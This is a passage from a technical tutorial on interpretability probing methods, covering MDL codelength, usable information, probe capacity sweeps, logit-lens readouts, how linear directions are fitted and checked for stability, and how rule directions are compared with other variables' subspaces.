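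Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong target. A code that replaces each sentence with a unique integer has the same mutual information with every property as BERT's activations do, but is far less useful. Readability depends on how easily a probe can extract the property. Ease can mean that a probe needs few examples, which codelength measures, or that a restricted kind of probe does well when examples are plentiful, which usable information measures.

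### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats the probe as a way to compress labels. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The paper's online code is one way to do this.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its training procedure and its random seed, so that the same data will give both of them the same probe.
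2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for a two-way rule.
3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, the label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.2 bits at p = 0.87.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice continues until Bob has every label.

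If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(r_j | h_j).

Consider an invented case with 1,000 two-way labels and two networks, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
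| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits |
| Total | | 290 bits | 430 bits |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits. The rule is more readable in A, where 100 examples are nearly enough to find it. An experimenter who trained on 400 labels and looked only at the final loss would miss this difference, because both networks end at 0.2 bits per label. Sending all the labels at that rate would take 200 bits. Voita and Titov treat the bits beyond those 200 as the description length of the probe itself, which is 90 bits for A and 230 for B.

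Their variational code pays for the probe openly. Alice sends the probe's weights, with no more precision than each weight needs, and then the labels. The total is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_j log₂ p_θ(r_j | h_j),

where α is a distribution over the weights that both agreed on beforehand, β describes how precisely the fitted weights must be known, and KL measures the bits needed to get from α to β. The two codes agreed on the main comparisons, and the online code is easier to implement because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

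Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the arbitrary tags also had a longer codelength (302 kilobits, against 173). The probe needed much more data to learn the arbitrary tags. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but their order by codelength stayed the same.

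The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8 per cent, and a probe on a version of ELMo with random weights above the embeddings scored 95.7. The untrained version needed 294 kilobits, about 50 per cent more than the trained version's 192.

The weakness of codelength is that it describes a dataset of one particular size, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose network B's final loss were 0.18 bits instead of 0.2. With 1,000 labels, A would still have the shorter codelength, at 290 bits to B's 418. With 9,000 more labels at the same final losses, B would have the shorter codelength, at 2,038 bits to A's 2,090, although neither network has changed. Whitney and colleagues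 propose fixing a target loss instead and measuring how hard it is to reach. In the original example, with a target of 0.2 bits, A's probe needs 200 labels and B's needs 400.

The order of the labels also affects codelength. If Alice sends the colour-or-shape examples in random order, later blocks repeat wordings from earlier ones, and a probe that memorises phrases will get a short code. If each block uses new wordings instead, codelength measures how quickly the probe learns something that carries over to other wordings.

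### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefine information relative to what an observer can compute. Let V be the set of predictors the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the rule is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, and usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the activation:

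H_V(r | h) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[h](r)],

I_V(h → r) = H_V(r) − H_V(r | h).

If V contains every possible function, the measure is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it can be much lower. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rule is their product, r = ab. The activation determines r, so it holds 1 bit of information about r. But no linear probe can do better than giving each value of r a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same combination of high total and low usable information for any label that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

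If the next layer computes ab and stores it in one entry, usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information can never rise in this way. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds nothing to what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn but makes the message usable to everyone else. Usable information addresses the argument from Pimentel and colleagues because a network can make the rule more readable than it was in the input, and this measures the increase.

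The experimenter trains a linear probe and uses its held-out loss as an estimate of H_V(r | h). A loss of 0.2 bits on a balanced rule gives 0.8 bits of usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families of predictors the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. The result depends on V, so a value is hard to interpret unless the type of probe is also given. Usable information also does not reflect how many examples the probe needed, so networks A and B in the codelength example both have 0.8 bits.

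Hewitt and colleagues extend the measure to cover what the activations add to a baseline, such as the surface features of the text. The usual method, which Braun's excess separability also follows, scores the baseline and the activations separately and subtracts. This penalises activations for lacking information that the baseline already has. Suppose a surface feature determines the rule in 800 of 1,000 prompts and gives no information about it in the other 200, while the activations determine it only in those 200. The baseline then provides 0.8 bits per prompt and the activations 0.2. Subtraction gives −0.6 bits, which wrongly suggests that the activations add nothing.

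Conditional usable information avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

I_V(h → r | B) = H_V(r | B) − H_V(r | B, h).

One probe receives the baseline joined to the activation, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. In the example, the baseline alone leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty and the baseline with the activation leaves none, so the activation adds 0.2 bits.

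Hewitt and colleagues used the method to revisit part-of-speech tags in ELMo, with the word embeddings as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline, the first layer after the embeddings added 0.20 bits and the second added 0.16. When they conditioned on it instead, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit was therefore information already in the embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had conjectured two years earlier. Conditioning made little difference for named entities and sentiment.

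Conditioning does not cure the problem Braun found with poorly fitted surface classifiers, because they make H_V(r | B) too high.

### Varying the capacity of the probe

A capacity sweep trains probes of increasing flexibility, from linear to large multilayer ones, and plots their scores. If the linear probe does as well as the others, a linear readout is enough. If the score improves only when probes have hidden layers, the network may represent the rule in a nonlinear form, or the larger probes may be computing it. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued for showing accuracy across a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one.

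*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* ran such a sweep of probe capacity on a robot-control model. The probes were trained to predict how much of a task remained, using either true or shuffled labels. The performance gap between the two stayed large even for high-capacity probes, which the paper takes as evidence that the signal comes from the layer rather than the probe. But fully shuffled labels produce a gap on held-out data at any capacity, because memorising them doesn't help a probe predict new examples. A sweep is more informative when the control labels follow a learnable pattern, as Hewitt and Liang's did.

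A high score can mean little, as results from the same model show. A linear probe at the layer used for the sweep explained 95 per cent of the variance in task progress. But when the experimenters changed the object named in the instruction, so that the robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task, the probe's estimate stayed nearly the same. The estimate probably depended only on the camera images. A comparison with shuffled labels would not reveal this confound or any other.

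An experimenter can also restrict the probe's input instead of the probe itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each activation to 64 numbers with a random linear map and trains the probe on those. It also trains probes on shuffled labels and a classifier on the text alone. If an activation has 4,096 entries and the noise is equal in all directions, the compression reduces the separation between two classes, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of about √(4096/64) = 8. If the probe can still read the rule, the rule must have a large effect on the activation. Failure is less informative, because compression may also hide a direction that is weak but perfectly consistent.

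### Reading a direction through the output vocabulary

The scores so far measure how well a probe recovers labels. For a language model, the experimenter can instead use the logit lens to see which tokens (words or pieces of words) a direction promotes. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to score each token. Multiplying a direction by the same matrix ranks the tokens by how strongly the direction promotes them, with no further training.

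Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied it to emotions in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each emotion's direction was the mean activation on stories about that emotion minus the mean on all stories, with components common in neutral text removed. For the 140 emotions whose name is a single token, Hollowell found the name's rank among the 256,000 tokens, and called emotions readable from the layer where the median rank fell below 10,000.

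In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the median rank was below that line from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it started near 128,000, the rank expected by chance, and was still about 25,500 at layer 21 in the base version. At layer 23 of 46, it dropped to about 6,300. Hollowell found that the similarities among the emotion directions also settled into their later pattern at layer 23, so emotions may become readable at that layer.

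However, the layer at which the rule becomes readable depends on the threshold. When Hollowell required a rank below 1,000, readability began at layer 29, and with a rank below 100 it began at layer 34, three-quarters of the way through the network. Hollowell had decided in advance that a stricter crossing would count as coinciding with the change in geometry if it fell within layers 18 to 28, but both came later. Any statement that a rule "becomes readable" at a certain layer has the same dependence on the threshold, which can be avoided by plotting the score at every layer.

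Information can be present even when the rank is poor. In all the Gemma models, directions built from the token embeddings alone already correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Yet at the first layer of the largest models, the vocabulary readout was at chance. Hollowell leaves open whether the late start comes from the model or the readout.

The words a direction promotes may not show whether it represents a rule. A direction that sets the rule "report the colour" need not promote the word "colour", because the network may never have to output that word. If the direction does promote it, the direction may encode the word in the cue instead of the rule. This readout is therefore best used to interpret a direction that has already passed the other tests.

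### Which score to use

| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover the rule on new wordings? | Held-out accuracy | The chance level and the best layer's score with shuffled labels |
| Does the direction rank the two rules correctly, wherever the threshold lies? | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance |
| How far apart are the rules once accuracy is perfect? | Margin on held-out examples | The spread of readings within each rule |
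| Could the probe have memorised particular words or cues? | Selectivity | Real and control accuracy separately |
| How many examples does a probe need to find the rule? | Online codelength | The number of labels and the loss in each block |
| How much can a linear probe extract when examples are plentiful? | Usable information | The type of probe |
| What do the activations add to the surface of the text? | Conditional usable information | How well the baseline probe fits |
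| Is a linear readout enough? | Capacity sweep | The same sweep on a control task with learnable structure |
| Which output words does the direction favour? | Vocabulary readout | Ranks at every layer, and those of random directions |

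## Finding the direction and checking that one is enough

A good probe score means that at least one direction separates the two rules, but usually many directions do. Suppose a probe has weights w, and the training activations h do not vary along a direction v, where w and v both have length 1. Then v·h is the same for every training example, so a probe with weights w + 100v gives the same readings once its bias b is adjusted to cancel the added constant, even though its direction is almost exactly v. With 1,000 training examples in a layer of 4,096 entries, there are more than 3,000 mutually orthogonal choices of v.

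A milder case appears in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used a logistic probe and the difference between the class means to find two directions at each layer that separate reasoning problems from factual questions. Near layer 15, both directions ranked held-out examples almost perfectly, but the cosine between them had fallen to about 0.75, from about 0.99 at the first layer. Later tests compare the rule's direction with others, remove it, or move activations along it, so their results depend on which direction the experimenter chose.

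### Four ways to fit a direction

Let c be the vector of covariances between each entry of the activation and the rule, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If the two rules are equally common and coded as r = ±1, then c is half the difference between the mean activations under the two rules, (μ₊ − μ₋)/2.

| Method | Weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | w = 2c | Includes chance differences along directions that vary a lot |
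| Least squares | w = Σ⁻¹c | Gives large weights to directions that hardly vary |
| Ridge regression | w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c | Depends on the penalty λ |
| Logistic regression | No formula; a search minimises the average of −log p for the correct label | Has no solution without a penalty if the training classes separate perfectly |

In the table, n is the number of examples and I is the identity matrix. Least squares minimises the squared difference between the probe's reading and r. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ‖w‖². It is the same as least squares when λ = 0, and its direction approaches the difference of class means as λ grows. Logistic regression also approaches that direction when the penalty on ‖w‖² is strong. If there is no penalty and the classes are perfectly separable, the logistic regression weights keep growing for as long as the fitting runs, so the direction can depend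 on when the experimenter stops.

Logistic regression can also separate the classes better than their means do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this to logistic regression using every training example rather than only the two class means.

### Why unpenalised probes favour directions that hardly vary

The weakness of least squares is easiest to see along principal components, which are mutually orthogonal directions chosen so that the activations' positions along them are uncorrelated. Because of this, the squared error has no terms that mix two components, and each weight can be found separately. Let z_j be the position of example j along one component and r_j its label, both with their means subtracted. The weight w on that component minimises

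L(w) = Σ_j (w z_j − r_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j r_j. Dividing both sides by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

A component unrelated to the rule will still have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_z σ_r/√n, where σ_z and σ_r are the standard deviations of the positions and the labels. Least squares divides this covariance by σ_z², giving a weight of about σ_r/(σ_z √n), so the weight is larger when the component varies less. Ridge regression keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n.

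Consider an invented case with 8,000 examples, σ_r = 1 and λ = 10,000, so that λ/n = 1.25.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with the rule | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the rule | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, hardly varies | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Unrelated, varies a lot | 160 | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

The least-squares direction lies 77° from the component that carries the rule, while the ridge direction lies within a tenth of a degree of it. The two probes still read the rule about equally well, because the least-squares probe's weight of 1.1 is on a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and shifts the reading by only about 0.01. The difference of class means follows the covariance column, so its error is along the component that varies most, where a chance difference between the classes puts it 61° from the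 right component.

### Testing the fitted directions by intervention

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the formula for the weights and tests its consequences in two networks. One is a four-layer transformer of width 64, trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a running probability for each state, and the probe reads those probabilities. The other is Llama-2-7B, where the probe reads a person's birth year, between 1900 and 1999, from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. This test uses 8,000 prompts.

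For comparison, they also fitted a direction directly to the results of interventions. In Llama, they replaced one person's position along a direction with another person's, and the intervention loss measured how far the model's predicted decade of birth was from the second person's. In the small transformer, the loss measured the error in the predicted output after they shifted the probabilities.

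| Network | Fit | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the causal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Causal fit | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
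| | Causal fit | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predicted the variable best but had almost no effect when used to change it. In Llama, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A combination of components might still have had an effect that no single component had, so Emneby and colleagues searched the space of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama. They found no direction in that space that changed the predicted decade.

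In Llama, the ridge direction largely ignored the component with the most variance, which had about 6,700 times as much variance as the ridge direction, so ridge regression did not succeed simply by following variance. Increasing λ past its best value made the interventions worse again. This may be due to chance covariances along high-variance components, the same problem that affected the difference of means in the invented case.

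These fits used no train/test split. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on held-out data would therefore have revealed the problem in Llama, but not in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe still predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe did.

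In the small transformer, an extreme case, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error. The activations came from the network's final normalisation step. Such a step typically subtracts each activation's mean, which removes all variation along one direction. Experimenters can avoid this failure by discarding components whose variance is close to the limit of numerical precision.

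Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by intervention loss, so they tuned the ridge probes with information they did not use for the least-squares probes. That choice alone cannot explain an angle of 26° to the causal fit, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be almost at right angles to it. But choosing λ by held-out accuracy may give a different direction. An experimenter who chooses λ by intervention needs fresh examples to test whether the network uses the rule, since the direction was selected for doing well on that kind of test. The theory covers regression on continuous variables, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic probes, which are more common, to future work.

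### Decoding weights and patterns

Large weights on irrelevant components are sometimes correct. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two brain-recording channels, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The best way to recover s is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the disturbance.

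Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights that extract a signal, called a filter, from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. Here the pattern is (1, 0), since a change in s alters only the first channel. In another of their examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel, where the class means are equal, gets twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

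They also give a way to convert weights into a pattern, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to find the brain areas that contributed to its decoder. For a single direction it is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The numerator is the covariance of each entry with the probe's reading, and the denominator is the variance of that reading. For least squares, w = Σ⁻¹c, so Σw = c, and the pattern is the difference of class means. Raising λ in ridge regression therefore moves the direction from the filter towards the pattern. This suggests another interpretation of the results from Emneby and colleagues. They moved activations along the probe's weights, but activations may not move in that direction when the variable changes, even if the direction is good for reading the variable. Converting the least-squares weights to a pattern first would have given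 the direction that their ridge probes approach as λ grows.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to neural networks and concludes that the pattern seems to be the better choice for specifying a concept. The argument assumes that an activation consists of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, and that the two concepts are independent. It therefore relies on a balanced design, because if colour varied with the rule, the difference of means would contain part of the colour direction.

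The conversion also discards information about the probe. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes with different weights but the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, and the pattern can be large at entries of the activation that the probe ignores. The pattern describes how the activations vary with the predictions, but the experimenter has to look at the weights to see which entries the probe used to make them.

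### Checking that the direction is stable

If a direction reflects the network and not chance, refitting the probe with another random seed or on other examples should give a similar direction. Before comparing directions, the experimenter has to express them in the same units. Many probes, including those in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use standardised activations, which are computed by subtracting each entry's mean m_i and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. A weight w̃_i on a standardised entry corresponds to w_i = w̃_i/s_i on the original one. To convert a difference of means, the experimenter multiplies each entry by s_i instead.

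Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the standardised weights are (1, 1). Dividing each weight by its entry's standard deviation gives the original weights, (1, 0.1). Multiplying by mistake gives (1, 10), whose cosine with the correct direction is 0.2. Standardising also changes the effect of a ridge penalty. An entry that hardly varied before now varies as much as any other, so the penalty no longer keeps its weight small.

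Probes with several classes need another correction because, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Subtracting the average weight vector across classes before taking cosines cancels any such shared vector.

Stopping the fit too early can make one direction look like several. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted a direction that predicts which of two items people prefer, and repeated the fit with ten seeds. After 1,500 training steps, the cosines between the resulting directions ranged from 0.68 to 0.97. After 10,000 steps, they were all at least 0.9997.

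Changing the data had a larger effect. Directions fitted on five different train/test splits had an average cosine of 0.86, but directions fitted on two separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.37. The cosine was probably higher across the splits because their training sets overlapped. Even so, readings from the two half-data directions correlated at 0.92, and both directions predicted preferences about equally well. They differed mostly along directions in which the data hardly vary.

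A cosine weighted by the covariance matrix ignores such disagreement:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to compare probes for different kinds of true and false statements in a language model. Each activation had 8,192 entries, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent. An experimenter who only wants to read the rule can rely on the weighted cosine. Removing the direction or moving activations along it also requires a high ordinary cosine, because these operations use the vector itself.

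Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state. They refitted their probes with five seeds. For Sudoku, probes for the same property had an average cosine of about 0.71 across seeds, compared with 0.035 for random directions. The three probes for a repeated digit in a row, column or box had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, and Rodrigues and Kang suggest that these probes read a shared direction for broken constraints. Oddly, the row probe is more similar to the column probe than to a row probe fitted with another seed. Probes fitted with the same seed probably share their training cells, and so the same chance fluctuations, which would make them more alike. Comparing the row probe from one seed with the column probe from another would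 remove this effect.

The maze results varied much more. In the high-level state, the probe for walls had a cosine of 0.79 across seeds, while the probe for dead ends was 83.5 per cent accurate with a cosine of 0.02. This accuracy may mean little if most cells are not dead ends. A probe for dead ends in the same state reached 96.6 per cent in the main experiment, so the refitted probes may have been poor fits. Low stability is better evidence about the network when the refitted probes are as accurate as the original.

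Stability can also differ between layers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resampled its training data 200 times and compared each new direction with the one from the full data. The average cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in later layers. The moral categories seemed most separate at layer 0, where their directions were among the least stable.

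A stable direction may still be the wrong one. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports directions for chemical properties with cosines close to 1 across 100 resamples, but warns that this stability does not rule out a confound.

### Testing whether one direction is enough

To test whether a single direction captures the difference between reasoning problems and factual questions, Nabi compared projections onto one direction with a probe on all 1,024 entries. With 200 examples of each kind, the mean-difference direction, the probe's weight direction and the full probe all reached 99.75 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers. Nabi concluded that the difference is effectively one-dimensional for these examples, arguing that if it were spread over length, topic and format, the full probe would have combined them and done better.

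The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because a linear probe for a two-valued label has only one weight vector and its score is already a one-dimensional projection. Projecting activations onto that vector must therefore give the same ranking and AUROC. The mean-difference direction is a separate estimate, but it also combines features. If topic and format each shift the activation, the difference of means is the sum of the two shifts. A classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991 on the same examples, so vocabulary could explain most of the separation.

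For a two-valued rule, a better test is to compare the single projection with a nonlinear probe, as in a capacity sweep. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes with two hidden layers on the same data as their linear ones. For Sudoku, the nonlinear probes' average gain over the linear ones at the last step was 0.7 percentage points in the high-level state and slightly below zero in the low-level state, and no property gained more than 1.9 points. A linear readout is therefore nearly sufficient for Sudoku.

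For mazes, they report gains of up to 17.4 points in the low-level state, mainly for whether a path connects start and goal. They place these gains at the last step, where the linear probe for that property was already 92.3 per cent accurate. That leaves room for a gain of at most 7.7 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A rule with more than two values may need several directions even when the readout is linear. If the rule determines whether the network outputs colour, shape or size, the three class means might lie on a line, which needs one direction, or form a triangle, which needs two. In general, K class means span at most K − 1 dimensions. The three probabilities in the small transformer of Emneby and colleagues add up to 1, so two numbers determine them and the probe's weights span a plane.

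The individual axes within such a plane may be arbitrary. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) split its probe into eight axes and refitted it five times. The refits reproduced the overall direction but not the separate axes. The experimenter can compare two planes using their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one plane and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors orthogonal to the first pair. The planes coincide if both angles are 0°.

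A single direction cannot preserve the order of a cyclic variable such as the day of the week, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If day k sits at the angle θ_k = 2πk/7, with Monday as day 0, its position is (cos θ_k, sin θ_k). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62, so a projection onto Monday's direction cannot tell them apart.

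A linear probe with one weight vector per day can still identify all seven days, because each day's position has its largest dot product with that day's vector. The probe's success therefore does not show that the days lie along one direction. The experimenter can fit two linear readouts, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, and check whether together they recover the day better than the best single projection does.

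Networks can also represent non-cyclic variables along curves. Emneby and colleagues cite later work by Modell, who steered Llama-2-7B along a curved representation of time. A curve in the year representation might help explain why even their causally fitted straight direction removed only about half of the intervention loss.

The useful directions may also change from one part of activation space to another. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region they fall in and their position within a small subspace specific to it. A similar problem arises when each input has its own direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotating one activation towards a direction built for that question raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. Using the average of these directions for each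 task left accuracy at 46 per cent. However, the researchers built each direction from states that had already produced the correct answer when transplanted, so it may contain the answer itself, which would differ from question to question.

### What a failed linear probe shows

If a linear probe scores at chance on new examples, the network may store the rule in nonlinear form, the rule may be readable at another position, or its direction may be too weak to find with the available data. The probe's training score helps narrow this down. A high training score points to overfitting, which a stronger penalty or more examples may reduce. If the training score is also at chance, the penalty may be too strong or the rule may not be linearly readable at that position.

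The experimenter can also measure how strong a signal must be for the probe to find it, by adding an artificial direction of known size to the activations, positive for one rule and negative for the other, and refitting the probe. Suppose the probe reliably finds the artificial signal when the class means are half a standard deviation apart, but not when they are a tenth apart. If the probe fails on the real activations, a direction of the larger size is unlikely, but one of the smaller size could still be there.

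## Testing whether the rule is separate from other variables

A stable direction used to read out the rule may also respond to colour, shape or the network's upcoming answer. A common first test is to measure the angle between the rule direction and the colour direction, but that angle is easy to misinterpret.

### What the angle between two directions shows

Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in a layer with 4,096 entries. A cosine of 0.01 between the two directions in such a layer is therefore weak evidence that they are separate, because two probes that fit only noise could produce it.

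Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, which makes larger cosines common. The effective dimension measures how many directions the activations substantially use. One version, the participation ratio, is

D = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along principal component i. If 50 components have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 50. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations then have cosines of about ±1/√50, or ±0.14. A cosine of 0.1 between rule and colour is six standard deviations from zero by the first baseline and less than one by the second. The second baseline suits differences of class means, because chance differences between groups follow the covariance of the activations. For other probes, the experimenter can shuffle the labels, refit both probes many times and see how large the cosines get.

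The effective dimension can be very small. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 recurrent networks on five choice tasks, with a cue indicating the current task. The participation ratio of activity within each task was about 2 for the tasks with two options and about 3 for the task with three. In two effective dimensions, the cosine between random directions typically has a size of about 0.7, so a cosine of 0.5 would be unremarkable. Because the cue is constant within each task, these ratios leave out any direction that distinguishes the tasks.

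Orthogonal readout directions can still give strongly correlated readings. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, but the first entry dominates both readings, so their correlation is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98.

Two readout directions can also be far from orthogonal even when one variable doesn't affect the other's reading. In the two-channel brain recording from Haufe and colleagues, the readout is (1, −1) for the signal and (0, 1) for the disturbance. Their cosine is −0.71, yet the disturbance cancels out of the signal reading completely.

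It is therefore better to measure how far colour moves the rule's reading. With w as the rule probe's weights and means from a balanced design, the relative shift is

w·(μ_red − μ_blue) / w·(μ₊ − μ₋).

A value of 0.5 means changing the colour moves the reading half as far as changing the rule does. A value of 0 means colour has no effect on average, but it could still raise the reading under one rule and lower it under the other.

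### Comparing subspaces

When the rule or the other variable needs several directions, the experimenter can compare their subspaces using the principal angles described earlier. Let the columns of A be orthogonal unit vectors that span the first subspace, and let the columns of B do the same for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB. For example, if the columns of A point along the first and second axes and those of B point along the first and third, the cosines are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The two planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular.

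Principal angles need a baseline too. The smallest angle between two random ten-dimensional subspaces is about 84° in 4,096 dimensions but about 40° in 50 dimensions. Without an estimate of the effective dimension, an experimenter could mistake 40° for evidence that the rule and another variable share a direction.

Cross-subspace prediction measures how much of one variable a decoder can still read after the activations are projected onto the other variable's subspace. Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, tried this on a simulated recurrent network that received two input patterns, each representing a different movement. For each input, they found the subspace that best predicted it. These subspaces had eight or nine dimensions on average. They projected activity driven by input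 1 onto the subspace for input 2 and applied the decoder for input 1. As a control, they used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

Across ten simulations, the subspace for input 2 preserved much more information about input 1 than random subspaces did, but a decoder trained on input 2 could not decode input 1. The two inputs occupied largely the same dimensions but lay along different directions within them, so overlapping subspaces do not imply a shared code.

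Comparing against random subspaces may exaggerate the overlap, because they usually capture less of the activity's variance than fitted ones. Any two variables that follow the high-variance dimensions would then appear to overlap more than chance. Random subspaces with matched variance would be a stricter comparison. A null result can also mislead when there is little data. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the subspace for artificially stimulated activity was no better than chance subspaces at predicting which image the mouse saw (p = 0.22), but this test had only seven sessions.

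### Training on red items and testing on blue ones

Cross-condition generalisation tests separation without needing a direction for colour. The experimenter fits the rule probe on red items only and tests it on blue ones, then repeats this with the colours swapped and averages the two scores. As with the held-out cue wordings earlier, the training data must exclude the whole test condition. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) call a variable "abstract" if it passes this kind of test.

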